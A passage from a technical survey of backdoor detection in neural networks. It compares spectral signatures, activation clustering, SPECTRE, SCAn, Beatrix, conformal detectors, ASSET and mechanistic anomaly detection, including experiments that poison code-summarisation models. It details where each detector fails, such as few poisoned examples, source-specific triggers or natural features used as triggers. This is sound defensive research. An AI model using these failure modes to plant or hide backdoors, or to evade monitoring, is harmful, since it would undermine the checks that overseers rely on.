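| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

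Retraining removed the backdoor even in the first row, where 57 poisoned images remained after filtering, because 57 were too few to reintroduce it. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter missed the most images where the backdoor was weakest, as expected of a method that relies on the network having learned a strong representation of the trigger. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

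The method could also treat natural variation as poisoning, since a class containing two kinds of object also has a direction of high variance. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and adding images of cars with a trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight trials, apparently because cats and dogs differed less from each other than either did from the cars with a trigger.

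### Two clusters under one label

Activation clustering looks for a separate group of examples rather than a direction of high variance. For all examples in a class, Chen and colleagues reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. They then split the examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

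K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class is poisoned, so the trainer needs a further test. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A score near 1 means two compact, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.
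- **Reclassification.** The trainer leaves one cluster out, trains a new model, and has that model label the missing examples. The score is the number that keep their old label divided by the number that go to the most common other class. A score below 1 counts as poisoned.

Suppose the suspect cluster holds 500 images labelled "4". If the new model classifies 5 of them as 4s and 460 as 3s, the score is about 0.01, and the trainer also learns that the attacker started from 3s.

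The clustering worked almost perfectly in the original experiments. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On American traffic signs, it made no errors with either 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. In the text experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative, and the clustering again made no errors. Common words in the larger cluster, of 4,798 reviews, included "bad" and "dull", while those in the smaller cluster, of 479, included "good", "fun" and the signature.

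Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests, but it requires an additional round of training. Across ten classes, every poisoned cluster scored 0.13 or less on this test, and every clean one scored at least 3.5. The silhouette score was much less clear. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, contrary to the paper's claim that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes when clean. Relative size can also fail to distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. The poisoned warning signs split 71 to 29, while a clean class of digits split 70 to 30.

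Chen and colleagues expected two clusters because the network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. This reasoning is close to the idea behind MAD, but they give a more specific explanation of why the difference should show in the activations. A network has to learn to tell the source class from the target class, so a poisoned 3 labelled "4" should still have activations like those of other 3s. The network doesn't need to learn differences within a class. When they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy instead of separating the three digits.

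On this account, the activations reveal a different mechanism only if training has separated clean and poisoned inputs. The digit experiments probably encouraged this separation. The same pattern made the network classify every digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the original digit as well as the pattern, which would tend to keep poisoned images near their source class.

### Few poisoned examples

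*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested both filters on CIFAR-10 with fewer poisoned images and less obvious triggers, and neither did well. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining. In the periodic attack, the trigger is a regular wave pattern over the whole image.

| Trigger and poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
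|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Periodic, 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic, 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

When 125 training images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the attack worked better after filtering with spectral signatures than with no filter. Hayase and colleagues explain that the filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. But removing 188 clean images raises the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so some of the attack's improvement may be chance variation between training runs.

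The result for 250 one-pixel images is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which the filter removed the backdoor at the same dose in a nearly identical network. The attacks used different classes and triggers, and a trainer cannot know which case applies. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to clustering, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to use but then deleted a fixed number of random examples from it, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the whole cluster as poisoned.

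Spectral signatures fail in these cases because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean images of a class have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the class is poisoned and lies 10 units away along the second axis. The total variance is about 100 along the first axis and 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75 along the second. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the first axis, on which the poisoned images look ordinary.

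SPECTRE's remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the first axis then has a variance of 1 and the second still has 5.75, so the top direction now points at the poisoned images. The whitened representation is

$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu),$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images alone.

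The trainer does not know which images are clean, so the covariance has to be estimated from the whole class. The ordinary covariance would scale the second axis by its inflated variance of 5.75, and the excess would disappear. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which is designed so that a small share of outliers barely affects it. Of 250 one-pixel images, SPECTRE removed 131 without whitening, 203 with the ordinary covariance, and 249 with the robust estimate. Of 250 periodic images, it removed 2, 105 and 248, respectively.

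The robust estimator's guarantee holds only for data that follows a multivariate normal distribution, and only with enough examples. The number needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions and the inverse square of ε. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, and the representations had 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto its top $k$ singular directions. Even with $k$ = 20 and ε = 5%, the formula gives 160,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't really cover its use here.

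### The QUE score

Once the data is whitened, the filter still needs a score for each example. Hayase and colleagues adapted the quantum entropy (QUE) score from earlier work in robust statistics:

$$\tau_i^{(\alpha)}=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q_\alpha\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)},\qquad Q_\alpha=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, including the poisoned ones, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 = \lambda_{\max}$ is their largest variance in any direction. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors and exponentiates the eigenvalues, so an eigenvector with variance $\lambda$ gets the weight $\exp\big(\alpha(\lambda-1)/(\lambda_{\max}-1)\big)$. If the variance is 1, as in clean data, the weight is 1. The direction with the largest variance gets the weight $e^{\alpha}$,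 which is about 55 for SPECTRE's α = 4.

At α = 0, all the weights are 1, $Q_0$ is the identity matrix, and its trace is $k$. The score becomes

$$\tau_i^{(0)}=\frac{\lVert\tilde h_i\rVert^2}{k}=\frac{(h_i-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\hat\mu)}{k},$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by a constant, so it ranks examples exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. As α grows without limit, the top direction outweighs all the others, and the score approaches $(v^{\top}\tilde h_i)^2$, where $v$ is now the top direction of the whitened data. This is the spectral-signature score applied after whitening.

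If three directions have variances of 5, 3 and 1, their weights at α = 4 are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, or 87%, 12% and 2% of the total. Suppose one example has whitened coordinates (1, 1, 6) and another has (4, 1, 1). The first is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance (38/3 = 12.7 against 18/3 = 6), but its QUE score is 1.6 and the second's is 14, because the second deviates in a direction where the whole batch varies too much. A single odd photograph can have a large Mahalanobis distance but adds very little variance to a class of 5,000.

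Hayase and colleagues compared the scores on three attacks and counted the poisoned images that the filter missed:

| Attack | Mahalanobis distance (α = 0) | QUE (α = 4) | Top direction only (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signature, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Weaker signature, 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Weakest signature, 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

They explain the pattern by how many directions the poisoned images stand out in. A strong signature spreads over several directions, so checking only the top one misses some images. When the signature is weak, it occupies few directions, and summing over all $k$ adds ordinary variation that hides it.

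The mean QUE score also helps to choose $k$. No fixed value works for every attack, since one attack needed $k$ to be at most 55 and another needed at least 85. With $k$ = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE can instead run the filter for every $k$, whiten all the data with the covariance of the images it kept, and choose the $k$ with the highest mean QUE score. If the filter has removed the right images, the removed images should stand out strongly from the rest. Choosing $k$ this way raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The same calculation across classes identified the target class in every trial where the attack had worked on more than a third of triggered images.

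SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, because it removes 1.5 times that number. The theory behind it has advanced a little. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses SPECTRE to select data for a second model, which it trains from scratch and stops early. The paper proves that this second model does not learn the backdoor, but only in a simplified setting and for the score at α = ∞.

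### Triggers that need a particular source class

SPECTRE deals with small numbers of poisoned examples, but source-specific triggers are a different problem. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins by measuring how strongly an input-agnostic trigger controls the representation. Tang and Wang's team poisoned a German traffic sign dataset with 200 images from a single class, or 0.5% of the training set, and the backdoor then worked on 54.6% of images from all classes. With the trigger added, the network also gave the target label to at least 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class.

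So the network recognised the trigger almost regardless of the sign behind it, and the representations of poisoned images formed their own group. In Chen and colleagues' account, poisoned images instead stay close to their source class. In both cases, the poisoned images lie apart from the clean images of the target class, which is all the filters need.

With a source-specific trigger, the network has to combine the trigger with the features of the source class. Tang and colleagues found that the poisoned images then mixed with the clean ones when plotted along the two main directions of the target class. As a result, the silhouette scores of poisoned classes were no longer distinguishable from those of clean classes, and activation clustering failed.

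Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail, but they omit the results for lack of space and argue that the method is a special case of activation clustering. It is not quite that, because spectral signatures rank examples along one direction and do not cluster them. Their claim that the method fails is plausible if the two populations really overlap, but an overlap in two dimensions does not rule out a gap in a direction with less variance, as the whitening example shows.

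Their own method, the statistical contamination analyzer (SCAn), uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It treats each representation as a sum,

$$r=\mu_t+e,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$, such as whose face it is, and $e$ is variation such as pose, lighting or expression. SCAn assumes that $e$ has the same distribution in every class. It estimates that distribution from a small clean dataset and then compares two explanations for each class in the training set. Under one, all the examples share a single identity. Under the other, there are two groups with identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same variation around each.

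To fit the two groups, SCAn assigns examples to them at random, estimates the two identities, and finds the direction that separates the groups best,

$$v=S_e^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2),$$

where $S_e$ is the covariance of the variation. It reassigns each example according to its position along $v$ and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether two groups explain the data so much better than one that the class is probably poisoned.

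The other classes help by showing how much a clean class normally varies. Suppose that clean classes have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and that 20% of the target class is poisoned and centered 3 units away from the rest. The two groups overlap, and together they have a standard deviation of about 1.56. Someone looking only at this class could mistake it for a clean class with slightly more spread, but knowing that every other class has a standard deviation of 1 gives them a reason to suspect two groups. SPECTRE also measures the gap against clean variation, but it has to estimate that variation from the poisoned class itself.

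Tang and colleagues report that SCAn detects both earlier attacks and source-specific ones. Unlike activation clustering and SPECTRE, it needs clean data, and they tested it with amounts between 1% and 10% of the training set. SCAn's assumption of equal variation across classes suits faces and traffic signs, because photographs of each face or sign vary in much the same ways. The assumption is less convincing for a class such as Chen and colleagues' warning signs, which included pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and road dips, and would vary more than a class of stop signs.

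A trigger can also change from one input to the next. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The “Beatrix” Resurrections*, point out that existing defences usually assume that all poisoned examples share one pattern, and that they fail when the trigger changes. Their method, Beatrix, detects backdoors with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together.

### Choosing the settings for code models

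Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that read and write code, usually with settings from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether these settings work well. They trained models to summarise Python functions and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, so that any function with the trigger would get the same false summary. The trigger was either fixed, partly random ("grammatical"), or adapted to the surrounding code ("adaptive"). Without a filter, the attack success rate was 100% for all nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate.

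With the usual settings for code models, the filter scores each example on its projections onto the top ten directions rather than only the first, and removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 alternatives, varying the number of directions from 1 to 50, taking representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two older code models), and removing 10% or 15% of the data. Each time, they retrained the model and measured the attack success rate again.

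| Trigger and poisoned share | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical, 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical, 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

In the other four cases, the usual settings already reduced attack success to zero. Le and colleagues count six cases in which the usual settings were not the best, but the attack success rates they report differ between the usual and best settings in only these five. They report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, which is the total improvement divided by six. The average over the five cases is 50 percentage points.

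The best number of directions depended on how much data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the average attack success rate was 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. This fits Hayase and colleagues' finding that weak signatures lie outside the leading directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences (6.4 and 1.5 percentage points) were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

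Le and colleagues looked for a way to compare settings that takes less compute than retraining the model each time. Earlier studies used recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes. Recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, and almost none when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. This is probably because a backdoor depends on how much poison remains. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes four fifths of it, the remaining data is still about 2% poisoned, and 1% was enough for an attack that always worked. Negative predictive value, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, had a correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success.

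This is useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, but a defender cannot calculate either number without knowing which examples are poisoned. Le and colleagues also found the best settings in the table by testing each retrained model with the trigger, which a defender would not know. The results therefore show how well spectral signatures can work on code, but they don't measure how well a defender would do.

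A smaller test used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, and poisoned 1% of the data. Going from 10 directions to 50 halved the attack success rate for the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%, and for the adaptive one, from 25% to 12.5%. The rate for the fixed trigger was 100% with both settings, although this trigger is in principle the easiest to find because it is the same every time.

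## What each method must be given

A method's requirements determine who can use it and which methods' scores can be compared with its own. The table below covers the perturbation tests, the training-set filters, the two MAD settings, and three methods that fall between the backdoor and MAD traditions. These three are Beatrix, from Ma and colleagues; the conformal detector that Xian, Wang and colleagues proposed in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023); and ASSET, from a 2023 paper of the same name by Pan, Zeng and colleagues.

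| Method | Poisoned training data | Class labels | Clean trusted data | Batch of test inputs | Bound on anomalies | Access to the model | What the trigger must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | No | No | Yes | No | No | Output probabilities | Work on any input and survive blending |
| SCALE-UP, TeCo | No | No | Only for the threshold | No | No | Predicted labels | Withstand image changes differently from ordinary features |
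| IBD-PSC | No | For the clean data | Yes | No | No | Weights | Work on nearly any input |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes | No | No | Maximum number | Activations | Dominate the variance within a class |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Yes | No | No | Less than half of a class | Activations | Put poisoned examples in their own cluster |
| SPECTRE | Yes | Yes | No | No | Estimated number, a small share | Activations | Add variance that clean data lacks |
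| ASSET | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | At most half | Activations | Make poisoned examples separable from clean ones |
| Beatrix | No | For the clean data | Yes | Optional | No | Activations | Change which features occur together |
| Conformal detector | No | No | Yes | No | No | Activations | Move the representation away from the clean mean |
| MAD online | No | No | Yes | No | No | Activations or weights | Nothing specified |
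| MAD offline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Activations or weights | Nothing specified |

STRIP does not require the defender to know what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the trigger works on any image and still works after that image is blended with another. Gao and colleagues present this as turning the attacker's strength into a weakness, which is fair if the attacker wanted a trigger with these properties. The defender cannot check whether the trigger has them, because the clean images used to set the threshold carry no information about it.

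The training-set filters mostly don't need clean data, but they assume that the anomalies are already in the data and make up a minority of it. Tran and colleagues' method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues treat the smaller cluster as poisoned because they assume the attacker cannot poison more than half the data. Without trusted data, a group's small size is nearly the only sign that it is abnormal. If 60% of a class were poisoned, filtering by cluster size would delete the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

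In online MAD, by contrast, the data used to build the detector may contain no anomalies, and the first one may arrive after deployment. Erik Jenner compares backdoors to failures that are very rare in training but must not happen even once in deployment. A bound on the share of anomalies doesn't help in the online setting, so the trusted set alone has to define what is normal. Johnston and colleagues point out that SPECTRE assumes rare anomalies and no trusted set, and that their own experiments reverse both assumptions.

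A trusted set can also be hard to obtain. Keenan and colleagues require inputs for which the defender trusts the model's internal mechanism as well as its output, and they concede that such a set may be difficult to find. Even collecting clean images is difficult if the trigger is invisible, since, as Ma and colleagues note, a person who inspects the images by hand will hardly notice it.

The MAD rows specify nothing about the trigger, but a MAD detector can still miss some triggers. Each detector measures something, such as distance in activation space, and it works only if the anomalous mechanism changes that measurement more than ordinary inputs do.

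### Turning a filter into a test-time detector

A filter compares examples that share a training label. A new input has no label, so the defender has to use the class the model predicts. This is a small change for activation clustering, because Chen and colleagues' pseudocode already groups the training examples by predicted class. A language model that writes free text may have no classes, in which case the defender has to compare each input with the whole trusted set.

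For online detection, the defender fits a description of the trusted representations and keeps it fixed while scoring new inputs. The description can be a mean and covariance, used to compute each input's Mahalanobis distance, or a set of clusters, used to compute its distance to the nearest centre. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted data around a new input with the density around that input's neighbours.

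Spectral signatures do not work very well after this conversion. The top direction of the trusted set is the direction in which normal inputs vary most, which may have nothing to do with the trigger. SPECTRE's QUE score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, because whitening the trusted data with its own covariance gives it a variance of 1 in every direction and leaves no excess variance to weight.

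For offline detection, the defender uses both the trusted set and a batch of unlabelled inputs. Johnston and colleagues whiten the batch with the covariance of the trusted data, then look for directions in which the batch still varies too much. Because they have a trusted set, they do not need SPECTRE's robust estimator, and anomalies may make up a large part of the batch. They also fit one normal distribution to the trusted data and another to the batch, and treat an input as suspicious if it is much more probable under the batch distribution than under the trusted one.

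Filters can perform poorly on new images when they have no trusted reference. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) ran activation clustering on held-out images, comparing clean sets with sets that also contained triggered images. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. The researchers had found the backdoors in normally trained models. Because the training data contained no poisoned examples, the networks had perhaps never learned to represent triggered images as a separate group.

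### Fifty triggered inputs, and one

A toy example shows why a filter's performance depends so heavily on the number of anomalies. Suppose representations have two coordinates. On clean inputs, the coordinates are uncorrelated, both have mean 0, and their standard deviations are 3 and 1. The trigger adds 20 to the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. A defender with no trusted data computes spectral scores for a batch of 1,000 inputs.

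| | 50 triggered inputs | 1 triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first coordinate | 9 | 9 |
| Variance of the second coordinate | 1 + 0.0475 × 400 = 20 | 1 + 0.001 × 400 = 1.4 |
| Top direction | Second coordinate | First coordinate |
| Score of a triggered input at (2, 20) | (20 − 1)² = 361 | 2² = 4 |
| Average score of clean inputs | 2 | 9 |

With 50 triggered inputs, the top direction is the one in which the trigger acts, and all 50 score far higher than any clean input. With one triggered input, the top direction reflects ordinary variation. The triggered input scores 4, lower than about half the clean inputs, even though it lies 20 standard deviations from the mean on the second coordinate, which the filter does not use. In this example, the top direction switches to the second coordinate once there are 21 triggered inputs.

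K-means has the same difficulty. It chooses clusters to minimise the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Giving the 50 triggered inputs their own cluster lowers that total by 19,000, while cutting the clean cloud in half lowers it by only about 5,700, so k-means separates the triggered inputs. If there is only one triggered input, giving it its own cluster lowers the total by 400, so k-means cuts the clean cloud in half instead. This produces two clusters of equal size, which is what Chen and colleagues expect from a class without poison.

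A trusted set solves this problem because it lets the defender flag the single triggered input as soon as it arrives. That input has a Mahalanobis distance of 20. If the clean data follows a normal distribution, only about one clean input in 3,000 has a distance above 4.

A batch is still useful when the trigger has a smaller effect. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates, whitened so that each has a variance of 1 on clean data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean input is 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A trigger that adds 4 to one coordinate raises the squared distance by about 16, which is easy to miss in a single input. But 50 such inputs in a batch of 1,000 raise the variance of that coordinate from 1 to 1.76. If the defender can use this excess variance to find the right direction, they can look for triggered inputs along it, about 4 standard deviations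 from the clean mean.

This only works if the anomalies have something in common. Keenan and colleagues think their gains from offline detection come partly from anomalous inputs that share a mechanism, so fifty inputs that were each anomalous for a different reason would presumably help much less. Waiting for a batch also delays detection. According to Ma and colleagues, SCAn needs roughly 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect further attacks, by which time an attacker may have got past an authentication system dozens of times.

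### Beatrix: which features occur together

Beatrix inspects one input at a time, using the model's activations and a small clean set, so it needs almost the same things as online MAD. Ma and colleagues designed it for triggers that differ from input to input. They argue that such triggers may barely change the average representation, so a detector should also look at how features occur together.

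At a given layer, a convolutional network produces $n$ feature maps, one per channel, each with $m$ positions. Beatrix arranges them as an $n \times m$ matrix $v$ and computes the Gram matrix $G = vv^{\top}$. An off-diagonal entry is large when its two channels respond strongly at the same positions. For example, suppose that on a clean image one channel has the values (3, 1) at two positions and another has (1, 3). Their entry is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. If both channels have the values (3, 1) on a triggered image, the entry is 10, although the average of each channel is still 2.

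Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

$$G^{p}=\big(v^{p}(v^{p})^{\top}\big)^{1/p},$$

where $v^p$ raises every activation to the power $p$, which gives more weight to strong activations. It joins the entries of all these matrices into one long vector. With 512 channels and orders 1 to 4, the vector has 525,312 entries, and nobody could estimate a covariance matrix of that size from a few clean images. Beatrix therefore treats each entry separately.

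For each class and entry, it computes the median and the median absolute deviation over the clean images. Values within ten deviations of the median count as normal. If an entry has a median of 6 and a deviation of 0.1, the normal range is 5 to 7, and a value of 10 contributes (10 − 7)/7 = 0.43 to the score. The final score is the average over all entries. Medians are less sensitive than means to a few bad images, which matters when the clean set is small or not entirely clean.

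Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class. They set the threshold by repeatedly holding out some of these images, scoring them against the rest, and choosing a percentile of the scores. In their tests, Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 images in a class were poisoned. Raising the highest order from 1 to 9 increased the time per image from 8.9 to 78.5 microseconds, and orders above 4 brought little further benefit.

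Beatrix has an optional offline stage that identifies the attacker's target class. It collects earlier inputs, divides those in each class into flagged and unflagged groups, and tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution. A class counts as a target if its result is far above the median over all classes. This comparison assumes that most classes are not targets, so it fails if the backdoor makes the model predict the next class for inputs from every class, which leaves no clean classes to compare with.

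Ma and colleagues argue for Beatrix partly by criticizing SPECTRE and SCAn for assuming that features follow a normal distribution. About 60% of the features they checked failed a normality test. The Mahalanobis distance can still rank inputs usefully when the data is not normal, but a defender should not set its threshold by assuming normality.

### The conformal detector: a limit on false alarms

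Xian and colleagues show how to set a threshold without such tables. Their defender can get the model's representation of any input, but cannot see the training set or change the model. The defender also has $n$ clean inputs from the same distribution as the clean training data, with $n$ set to 1,000 by default.

The method works with any score. The defender chooses the highest FRR they will accept, $\alpha$, and the risk $\delta$ they are willing to take of exceeding it. After scoring the clean inputs, they set the threshold $\lambda$ so that

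$$\hat F(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat F(\lambda)$ is the share of clean scores at or below $\lambda$. Without the square root, this would be the ordinary percentile rule that Gao and colleagues approximated with a normal distribution. The square root is a safety margin. In a finite sample, the observed share can differ from the true share, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ it differs by no more than this margin at any threshold. The FRR on new clean inputs is then at most $\alpha$.

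With 1,000 clean inputs and a 5% risk, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee an FRR of at most 5%, the defender must set the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores, so only about seven of the 1,000 clean inputs exceed it. The method cannot guarantee an FRR of at most 1%, because the margin is larger than 1%. It then uses the highest clean score as the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies. At the same risk, a 1% guarantee would require more than 18,000 clean inputs. This is a serious limitation where attacks are rare.

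The guarantee also does not limit the FAR. A detector that scored every input at random would satisfy it. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove anything about how many triggered inputs a detector catches without assumptions about those inputs.

For the score itself, they start from a simplified case with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector. The best possible score there compares an input's distance from the clean mean with its distance from the mean of triggered inputs. A real defender does not know where triggered inputs lie, so the practical version keeps only the distance from the clean mean. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance with a smoothed covariance matrix,

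$$M_\beta=(1-\beta)\,S+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I,$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the clean representations, $d$ is their number of dimensions, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The second term adds the same amount to the variance in every direction, so the matrix has an inverse even when there are fewer clean inputs than dimensions.

The theorem requires the clean scores to be independent, which is not quite true here because Xian and colleagues use the same clean inputs to estimate the mean and covariance and to set the threshold. Those inputs will tend to look slightly more normal than new ones. A defender could avoid this by splitting the clean set in two. The effect seems to have been small, since the measured FRR on German traffic signs matched the theoretical limit for all ten attacks.

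The guarantee holds only if new clean inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. It no longer holds if, for example, a camera that supplied only summer photographs starts to send photographs of snow-covered signs.

### ASSET: a clean set against a suspect one

ASSET filters training data, but unlike the older filters it needs a clean set. Pan and colleagues use 1,000 unlabelled images for this. ASSET trains a new network to behave differently on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

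The training alternates between adjusting the network to lower a loss on some images from the clean set and adjusting it to raise the same loss on some images from the suspect set. Most suspect images are clean, and the two steps roughly cancel out for the clean ones. The poisoned images end up with a high loss because nothing cancels the increase. The loss is the variance of the network's raw outputs across classes, so it needs no labels. For example, it is 0 for outputs of (2, 2, 2) and 8 for (6, 0, 0).

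This simple version works poorly when poisoned examples are rare. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned, a group of 128 suspect images contains fewer than one poisoned image on average, so the step meant to raise the loss of poisoned examples acts almost entirely on clean ones. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop, which trains a small network on features from the backdoored model to distinguish the clean set from the suspect set. The network cannot distinguish the suspect set's clean images from the clean set, so the images it assigns to the suspect set with the most confidence are probably poisoned. The method raises the loss only on those images.

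To choose a threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the suspect data with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the other half, and removes examples that would be very improbable under it. This step requires that at most half the data be poisoned. Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, ASSET does not need an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, which Pan and colleagues consider hard to get in practice.

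Jenner sees ASSET as an instance of a more general idea for MAD, which is to search for an explanation of the model's behaviour that holds on all the trusted data but fails on a new input. If such an explanation exists, the input is suspicious. Replacing the suspect training set with a batch of inputs from deployment would turn ASSET into an offline MAD detector. An online version would take a lot of compute, because the defender would have to train a network for each new input. Johnston and colleagues compare two normal distributions, which takes much less compute. They describe their method as very loosely inspired by ASSET.

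### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison must give every detector the same backdoored models and the same triggered inputs. Retraining a nominally identical model can change a score more than switching methods does, as SCALE-UP's very different results on WaNet showed. *BackdoorBench* (2024) helps by putting 20 attacks and 32 defences in a single codebase. A comparison should also count the same inputs for every method, either all inputs that carry the trigger or only those on which the backdoor works.

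Each method should receive the same trusted set too. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in every setting. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class, which is 300 images on CIFAR-10 but 3,000 on a dataset with 100 classes. The source of the trusted data matters as much as its size. Image studies often draw trusted and test images from the same collection, whereas Johnston and colleagues took their trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and their test questions from the hardest. A detector in their setting has to find the anomalies while ignoring the difference in difficulty.

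Online and offline scores should not be ranked against each other, and neither should filtering and test-time detection results. Tran and colleagues' filter could miss 57 of 250 poisoned images and still succeed, but a test-time detector that missed 57 of 250 triggered inputs would let 57 attacks through.

The experimenter also has to choose settings without looking at the answers. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer at which their filter removed the most poisoned images on average, which a defender could not have known. Thresholds raise the same issue. Keenan and colleagues compare detectors with methods that repair the model, using the defence effectiveness rating (DER),

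$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. For each detector, they use the threshold that gives the highest DER. This treats all the detectors alike, but it probably flatters those whose best threshold is hard to predict from clean data.

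The DER also depends on how the experimenter counts flagged inputs. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 99%, and a detector flags 5% of clean inputs and 95% of triggered ones, whether or not the model classified them correctly. If flagged clean inputs count as errors, as they do for Keenan and colleagues, the DER is 0.947. If the experimenter leaves them out of the accuracy calculation, the DER rises to 0.970 because false alarms no longer lower it.

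Finally, the methods should use similar amounts of computation, or at least have their computation reported next to their scores. The Mahalanobis distance needs one pass through the model per input, while STRIP used up to 100 extra passes and Keenan and colleagues' method needs repeated passes and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running their method only on inputs flagged by a low-compute activation monitor with a low threshold. This combination should be compared with the activation monitor alone at the same FRR.

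## What theory says about detection without such assumptions

Every classical detector relies on some assumption about the trigger or the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that filters that search a training set cannot work without one, because a trigger can be the kind of feature that occurs in the data anyway.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a photographer who liked putting hats on cats could have innocently produced much the same training set. An attacker may not need to touch the training data at all. With ordinary ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a photograph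 can be enough to get the label "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

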